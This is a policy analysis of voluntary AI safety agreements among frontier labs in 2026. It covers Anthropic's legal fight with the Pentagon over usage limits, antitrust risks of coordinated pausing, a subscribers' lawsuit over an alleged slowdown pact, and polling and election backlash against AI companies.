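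Karpf and Sacks also both criticize METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested. Sacks calls it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and Karpf cites the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has since published a finding about Anthropic's accelerating research, and Anthropic had no power to veto its publication. This partly answers the criticism of METR's independence, but not of its authority, since Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

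Attacks from both sides may damage an agreement less than an attack from one. A company can't escape attacks from both sides by changing its political allegiance, and leaving the Accord would satisfy neither Karpf, who wants enforcement, nor Sacks, who wants the companies to act on their own.

### Money and party labels

Some attacks try to label safety work as partisan. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, a column in the conservative outlet The Blaze, says that Anthropic has wrapped its ambitions in the "bizarre, left-wing ideology" of effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors fund much AI safety research. So far, people have associated the label with Anthropic more than with any agreement. The Accord's signatories include Musk, Huang and Zuckerberg, who would be hard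 to present as a left-wing faction.

Critics support the label by pointing to who funds AI safety advocacy and journalism. Townhall's column on capture says Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. It adds that the first groups to spread a resigning Anthropic researcher's warning in September were financed through a fund that directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, another Anthropic investor. Wilcox names the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund. The centre makes institutional grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more and has placed fellows at the Guardian and Fast Company.

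Both columns are hostile to Anthropic, and neither shows that the company directed any of this spending. Townhall doesn't break down the $1 billion, which may include a good deal of research funding. The donors could also be sincere, since someone who fears AI might well fund campaigners and invest in the developer that seems most careful. But the overlap is a problem for a voluntary agreement, which relies on outside evaluators everyone can trust. If the same few donors have funded the evaluators, the campaigners and one of the companies, opponents can dismiss an unfavorable report on a rival as factional.

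The best evidence on elected officials suggests that they were less divided than this rhetoric. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI changed as follows:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
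| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Gap in percentage points | 32 | 16 |
| All officials | 56% | 74% |

The gap between the parties halved in the year ChatGPT came out. Officials of both parties also expected similar effects from AI, and differed more over what to do about them.

The respondents were local officials, and the second survey was in May and June 2023, before the first White House commitments and long before the disputes of 2026. The questions were about regulation, and someone who opposed regulation might have been happy with a voluntary agreement. Hatz and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people tend to adopt their party leaders' views on polarised issues. If that holds for AI, the attacks by Sacks and Trump could widen the gap again, even among people who see the risks similarly.

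### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government went beyond rhetoric and punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on how the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, could use Claude. Anthropic had set these limits itself rather than through an agreement with other companies, but the case shows that a government can punish a company for keeping a promise its rivals have not made.

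Judge Rita Lin describes the history, most of it undisputed, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude.

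In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's rivals as well.

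Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, told him that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. After that he would declare the company a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it as a supplier that might sabotage its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the supply chain threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the Defense Production Act threat treated it as essential.

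Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth followed with the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He completed the paperwork on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

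OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time of the ban. The Information published what it described as a memo from Amodei to his staff, in which he called the safety layer in that deal "safety theater". Some of OpenAI's employees sided with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in their personal capacities, and another from four technology trade associations.

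### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as saying that if the chain of command were the concern, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". Michael called her decision "a disgrace".

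On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. MeriTalk, a government technology site, reports that the ruling also covered eight other agencies that had dropped Anthropic's products. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

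The appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on 25 September, by two to one. Both rulings can stand, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), because the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers manipulation by "any person", even without hostile intent. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the legal question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

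The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the government-wide ban and the boycott of Anthropic's other business remain blocked. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

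If both rulings stand, a company can criticise the government's AI policy fairly safely, but it can lose defence business over limits it builds into a model. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could presumably use the same reasoning against any of them.

### What punishment does to a shared promise

Suppose the signatories had jointly promised to forbid the same two uses. In the repeated game, an attack that costs each loyal company 1 per period raises the lowest d at which it keeps its word from 0.5 to 0.67. If the government also gives the lost contracts to whoever breaks the promise first, T rises from 10 to 11 and the threshold rises to 5/7, or about 0.71. If the attack costs each loyal company 3 per period, a company earns no more by keeping the promise than by letting it collapse. The threshold is then 1, and no company that cared only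 about these payoffs would keep its word.

Anthropic kept its limits anyway. It said giving them up would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it, and the support from rivals' employees suggests that its stand also helped its reputation among the people it wants to hire. Anthropic could probably also withstand the penalty. It told the appeals court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month, and Wilcox puts the company's value at roughly $1.5 trillion in its autumn share sale. A smaller company might have given in before any court could help it.

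Competition, the reason Anthropic gave, explains the weakening of its other promises better than the dispute with the Pentagon does. The version of its safety framework that dropped the unilateral pause commitment took effect on 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth ("Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy", Anthropic, April 2026). But the Pentagon was asking about military uses, not pauses in training, and a company is unlikely to write a 14,000-word explanation in response to a meeting held the same day.

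The dispute also did not keep Anthropic out of the Accord, which Amodei signed beside Trump four days after the appeals court ruled against his company. The Accord does not limit how the government may use a model.

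## Antitrust law as a threat to cooperation on safety

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for limits that the company had set on its own, whereas antitrust law is a risk when companies set limits together, because it forbids competitors to agree to restrict competition. A company can slow its own work as much as it likes, but it may break the law if it agrees with its rivals to slow down.

### What Section 1 forbids

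Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American rule on agreements between competitors, bans "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A plaintiff first has to show that separate companies made an agreement, though not necessarily a signed one. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to make other cinemas charge a minimum price. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held that competitors who knowingly accept an invitation to a common plan can form a conspiracy even if they never discuss it with one another.

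Similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough on its own to establish an antitrust violation. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court threw out a complaint against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each had good reasons to do so independently.

If there was an agreement, a court decides how closely to examine it. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show harm to competition, the defendants can answer with benefits to competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefits. A few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", which means the court doesn't ask whether they did any good. The Supreme Court's reason, quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026),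 is that "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

Losing such a case is expensive, since private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

### Why safety may fail as a defence

The most awkward precedent for AI companies is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a prospective client until the client had chosen one of them, so clients couldn't compare prices. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not defend their rule by arguing that competition would harm it.

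The ruling still allows some arguments that mention safety. Companies could say, for example, that a common safety test benefits competition by helping customers compare products. They would struggle to defend a joint slowdown with the reason they have given for wanting one, which is that competition makes them develop AI too fast. The "intense competitive pressure" in the July staff letter is therefore a poor legal defence of coordination, although it is a good policy argument for it.

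Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks judges might treat frontier AI more leniently because the harms could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought from the companies. A collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so this distinction depends mostly on how large the harm is.

### Four ways to cooperate

Sharing safety information carries the least antitrust risk. If one company tells another about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards, each still decides what to build and when to release it. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the benefit is easy to explain. The risk rises if the companies also discuss prices, release dates or planned training runs, because rivals can use that information to avoid competing.

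Courts also usually judge common testing standards under the rule of reason. A shared test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon leaves companies free to compete on everything else. But companies have abused safety standards before. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product, and the Supreme Court refused to give them antitrust immunity. Companies also take on more risk if they agree to withhold every model that fails a test, because that limits output. The Accord's signatories face less risk as long as each decides for itself what to do with its results.

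Companies could instead sign separate contracts with one auditor. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if it only reports on each company's practices, each company still makes its own decisions. That would no longer be true if the contracts obliged every company to pause when any one of them failed a test. Competition lawyers call this structure "hub and spoke", with the auditor as the hub. A court would ask whether the companies had in effect agreed with one another, for instance because each signed only on condition that the others did.

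A joint pause carries the most risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out the most developed proposal in 2023, under the name of coordinated pausing. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Developers investigate the dangerous capability and reduce the risk.
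5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes a developer pause. The assessments in the last column follow Felstead.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A joint commitment by the developers | High, because a court may treat it as an output limit and illegal per se |
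| One auditor | The auditor, under a contract with each developer | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output |
| Legal requirement | A statute | Little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Voluntary pausing is therefore the option with the least legal risk that companies could adopt today, but it gives them no assurance that their rivals will pause too. Felstead points to a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. No company paused, although tens of thousands of people signed the letter.

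### Evidence of an agreement

The features that would make a pause reliable are also the ones a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement, a problem Felstead calls "the real quagmire". A firm commitment assures each company that it won't be pausing alone, but it is also the agreement that a Section 1 claim requires. The duty to notify rivals of a failed test spreads the pause to similar models, and the notices would show that one company's result led the others to cut output. Verification creates records of what each company promised and whether it complied. Penalties for cheating make the promise credible, but they also show that the companies gave up the freedom to act independently.

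The repeated game gives a rough estimate of how much lawsuits could offset the benefit of inspection. If an inspector spots a breach at once, when rivals would have needed two periods, the bar for keeping the promise falls from about 0.71 to 0.5. But if the inspected agreement also exposes every company that keeps the promise to lawsuits with an expected cost of 1 per period, and a company can avoid this cost by breaking the promise, R falls from 7 to 6. The bar then rises to 4/6, or 0.67, and most of the benefit of inspection is gone. With an expected cost of 2, the bar is 0.83, so the promise would be harder to keep than with no inspector.

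Antitrust liability also gives companies an unusual reason to leave a safety agreement openly. To show that it has withdrawn from a conspiracy, a company generally has to act against the conspiracy's aim and tell the other participants. Quietly ignoring the agreement may not be enough, although doing so has few consequences for a signatory under most other kinds of pressure. A company that wants to stay could instead ask for vaguer wording, since it is hard to find an unlawful agreement in a text that commits nobody to anything.

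### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, gives the fullest account of the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*. The suit makes a single claim, under Section 1. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs live in Florida and California. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country, and they want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

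The plaintiffs' theory of harm is unusual because no price went up. They argue that a subscription buys access to a company's best models and to the improvements it keeps shipping, so a subscriber who pays the same price for slower improvement is overcharged. Suppose an agreed slowdown makes a $20 subscription worth $1 a month less. Triple damages would be $3 a month for each subscriber, or $360 million a year for ten million subscribers. The plaintiffs concede the effect hasn't yet shown up in products, since developing a model takes months, but they say the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models.

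The alleged agreement consists mainly of public statements, beginning with Amodei's essay of 12 September and the endorsements by Musk, Altman and Hassabis the same day. Two days later Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". The complaint also describes a working group of company representatives that had met regularly since July. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

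The plaintiffs use the companies' legal caution against them. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver from antitrust law, and Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. According to Stan, the plaintiffs treat the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, companies will have a reason to avoid asking publicly whether a safety agreement is legal.

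The plaintiffs' objection, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, is that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Nor do they object to the companies asking the government for regulation. They do not claim that the safety fears are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety.

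The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement to slow down looks thin, though. *Interstate Circuit* helps them, since the essay could be read as an invitation and the replies as acceptances. But the film distributors in that case went on to do what the letter asked, whereas Altman committed OpenAI only to using outside evaluators, which doesn't limit output, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all. Google kept releasing models through the autumn. OpenAI did say in September that it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, and Anthropic announced its own delay at the end of November. The plaintiffs could cite both, but each company tied its decision to its own safeguards rather than to its rivals' actions, so the decisions look more like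 independent ones. The working group could be more dangerous to the companies than the posts, because a court can order them to disclose what they said there.

The companies' best defence is probably that they never agreed to anything that would have slowed them down. They could win on that ground without establishing that agreeing to slow down would be legal.

None of the four defendants immediately commented when the Associated Press asked (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their formal responses were due on 14 and 15 October. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and move it to arbitration, a private procedure outside court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims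 In AI Antitrust Class Action* that a judge had refused to let the company split off. That ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had an agreement. Levine gives 23 December as the date of the first case conference.

In a separate lawsuit, several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco in November to bar the same four companies and Meta from developing more advanced models, Hindustan Times reports. The two lawsuits are compatible, because companies that stop under a court order have not agreed among themselves to stop.

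### What the agencies have done

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, have lately offered companies less guidance on working with competitors. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on the subject, which dated from 2000. They told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead, according to American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the agencies had earlier withdrawn healthcare policy statements describing some kinds of information sharing that they would not challenge.

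The antitrust agencies once warned that companies may avoid even useful cooperation if they think the law is hostile to it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes that warning and Anthropic's statement that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards".

The Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry on 23 February 2026 into whether to write new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The FTC asked about topics including joint licensing, algorithmic pricing and information sharing. The agencies extended the comment deadline from 24 April to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). Felstead reports that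 several submissions asked for protection for safety work between AI companies. The FTC's current investigation of AI companies concerns consumer protection, not their cooperation with one another.

New guidelines would reduce the risk of a federal case, but they wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. The subscribers could have sued even if both agencies had approved of everything the companies did. Trump's signature on the Accord doesn't give its signatories immunity either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that even the officials' tacit approval would not have protected them.

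### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei wrote that the government need not join the companies' discussions, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He didn't specify in that phrase which conversations he meant, and the choice matters. Sharing information about flaws is probably legal already, so companies need an exemption least for that. A joint pause is where they need one most, and also where it would be easiest to abuse.

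Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition. David Sacks had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting to form a cartel. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer their own plan for structuring safety talks.

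Altman's willingness to start without an exemption gives the critics some support, since it suggests that the law doesn't block much of the useful work. But he was talking about building confidence in each company's safety, while Amodei also wanted common limits on the pace of progress. A company could sincerely think it needs an exemption only for the limits. It is harder to say how much the law has held the companies back, because competition alone would explain why nobody has agreed to a joint limit, and a company that doesn't want one could use the law as an excuse.

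Felstead supports a narrow mechanism for safety coordination but opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies. He wants new guidelines to explain when the rule of reason would apply to a pause. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, though he considers it the least likely in the near term.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also preferred guidance to an exemption, and virtually none wanted Congress to write one. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked them in November whether existing law could handle an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan that companies have described in advance. One expert pointed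 to a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another wanted government regulation, arguing that developers lacked the incentive to make AI safe themselves.

The Chamber doesn't say how many experts replied, and its question combined very different kinds of cooperation. One expert thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but another objected that *Professional Engineers* arguably stops courts and agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. If the second expert is right, the agencies could issue guidelines saying they won't sue over a pause, but that wouldn't make the pause legal.

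Congress has granted narrow antitrust exemptions before, including a 2015 law, with an expiry date, that let companies share information about cyber threats. That law is a fair model for sharing information about dangerous AI capabilities, but not for a pause, because companies can warn one another about hackers without holding back any products.

### The position in the European Union

EU law would also make a joint pause legally risky. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". It also covers coordination that falls short of an agreement. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The Commission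 treated this as a cartel even though the collusion concerned only technical development.

Unlike Section 1, Article 101 contains a written exception. An agreement can be lawful if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate it. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let washing-machine makers jointly stop producing their least energy-efficient models, partly because society would gain from lower pollution. AI companies might use a similar argument to defend an agreement not to release models that fail a safety test. A pause by every frontier developer would be harder to defend, because it might leave no competition at the frontier while it lasted.

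## Public backlash and how it differs between countries

A court can order companies to stop cooperating, but public opinion affects a company only when somebody acts on it. Voters can elect legislators who would replace a voluntary agreement with a law. Residents can block data centres, the computer facilities where companies train and run their models. Employees can quit, and customers and investors can take their money elsewhere.

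### How opinion reaches a company

Employees had a visible effect in 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports light federal regulation, and planned to give another $25 million. In June the fund helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Brockman dropped the second donation amid heavy protest from OpenAI's staff. Employees can also press several companies at once, as they did in the July letter on pacing.

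There is less evidence that customers or investors punish careless companies. The subscribers who sued in September complained that a slowdown would give them a worse product. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay, but partly for technical reasons.

Residents have the most direct power, since a company can't train a larger model without somewhere to put the computers. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August poll of 1,000 American adults, in which 65% opposed building data centres in their communities, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. When asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

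Most of this opposition therefore has little to do with what the safety agreements cover. A company could keep every promise in the Accord and still fail to get a site approved, because the Accord doesn't address a data centre's noise or water use.

Politicians make promises under this pressure too. Governor Greg Abbott had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he said the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that Public Citizen found the state still issuing some, after which Texas shut down its automatic permit system. The outside check made the promise more effective, as such checks sometimes do with companies, but Abbott still lost his election.

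### What Americans told pollsters before the Accord

Three national polls in the two weeks before the Accord was signed measured Americans' views on the speed of AI and who should control it.

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online, finishing on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Some 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Many lacked confidence that the companies could regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

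The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults from its randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most thought the United States needed AI to stay competitive and had to develop it faster than China. They also doubted that companies would manage AI responsibly on their own, and thought companies and government should share the responsibility.

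Many people want both safe AI development and an American lead, and will say so if a pollster asks about each separately. The Reuters poll made respondents rank the two, and 73% put safe and responsible development first, while 23% chose keeping the lead. This is why its result seems to conflict with the CBS result on China. An American politician can therefore cite a real poll in support of either racing or slowing down, so public opinion constrains politicians less than you would expect from the headline numbers.

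Americans' views on AI differ by party, though less than on many other issues. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reports that people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. CBS, which asked different questions, found that views did not closely follow age or party.

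Trump's opposition to a slowdown thus put him at odds with about half of his own party's supporters, and 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. The Democrats had hardly gained from this, with 23% of adults trusting them more on AI, 21% trusting the Republicans more, and 39% trusting neither. A company that offends only one party's voters can hope for a friendlier government after the next election, but a company facing this backlash would have to reassure voters of both parties.

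### AI in the November elections

The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of Congress. Brockman and Dario Amodei, who had both signed the Accord five weeks earlier, were donors to groups on opposite sides. Leading the Future, whose donors included Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and had Amodei as a donor, spent more than $63 million.

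Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won (85%), compared with ten of 17 for Public First (59%). But many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and would have won without its support.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers only competitive races. The side backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries lost nine of the 12 races called by the morning after the election. The industries' funds spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. This is probably better evidence about crypto than about AI, because the crypto fund Fairshake alone spent $166 million over the election cycle.

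The AI funds had largely withdrawn by then. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they changed tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties. According to Sledge's figures, as relayed by the newsletter HR NEWS in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. One exception was South Carolina, where a fund linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

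Voters rejected data centres more clearly than they rejected any candidate. By Talking Points Memo's count, measures limiting their construction passed in 40 of 41 cases. NDTV Profit reported that 43 cities voted for restrictions, so the two outlets were probably counting different things. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The issue was crucial to their vote for Congress for 23%, and a major factor for another 33%. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

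It is much harder to say how many seats AI decided. Voters were more concerned about the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy than about AI. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the local Democrat for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to planning to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But some voters may have adopted their preferred candidate's view of data centres instead of choosing the candidate because of it. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republican voters also opposed a local data centre, but they still mostly voted Republican.

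The winners' beliefs about the result may matter more to companies than its true cause. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, called the result an "early tremor" of a larger revolt over AI. Some politicians whom Leading the Future supported have also disappointed the fund. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails, and Florida's Republican governor-elect, Byron Donalds, endorsed state AI rules that the fund's donors oppose.

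### Does backlash produce agreements or discredit them?

Backlash could push companies into an agreement if they hope that good behaviour will prevent a stricter law. The timing fits this. The polls came in September and the Accord at the end of that month. The signatories agreed on deadlines with the administration a month after the elections and a month before the new Congress. But the hacking incidents and Trump's sponsorship could also explain the timing, and no evidence has come out that the signatories were responding to polls.

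The opposite effect is also plausible, because people who don't trust companies to regulate themselves may see a new promise as an attempt to escape regulation. All three September polls ended before the Accord existed, so they don't measure the public's reaction to it. The NBC exit poll five weeks later suggests that the Accord had not reassured many people, but this is weak evidence without an earlier answer to the same question. Trump's signature is unlikely to have reassured the two-thirds of adults who disapproved of his handling of AI.

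The repeated game shows when each effect should be stronger. The threat of a law lowered the bar to about 0.38 because the law would come only if the agreement collapsed. If voters instead refuse to accept any agreement as a substitute for a law, then a law that lowers each company's payoff by 2 per period will come whether or not the companies keep the agreement. R, T and P then fall to 5, 8 and 2, and the bar returns to (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 0.5.

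Public anger therefore supports a voluntary agreement only while legislators might still accept the companies' good conduct as a reason to hold off on legislation. An agreement that calmed the public completely would also lose this support. Conditions may be best for the Accord when the public distrusts it enough to keep watching and Congress is still undecided.

Something like that situation seems to exist in December 2026. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending. But a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough support to override his veto. So the threat has grown but is still not very large, at least while Trump is president.

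Much of the backlash is directed at AI companies whether or not they keep their promises, so it gives them little reason to keep them. The pollsters asked about AI companies as a group, and residents object equally to data centres built by careful and careless companies. The protest by OpenAI's employees was different because it was about what one executive had done.

### An experiment in seven countries

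American polls can't show how a signatory's public would react in Germany or China. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, gave the same choices to 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random.

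Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

A respondent might have to choose between a national safety rule from government authorities and an international innovation rule from technology firms. That single choice doesn't show which feature mattered. Over many thousands of random pairs, however, safety proposals come from government authorities and technology firms equally often, and are national and international equally often. If people still choose the safety proposals more often, safety must be the reason. Having to choose between two proposals also makes it harder for people to ask for everything at once, as they can in an ordinary poll.

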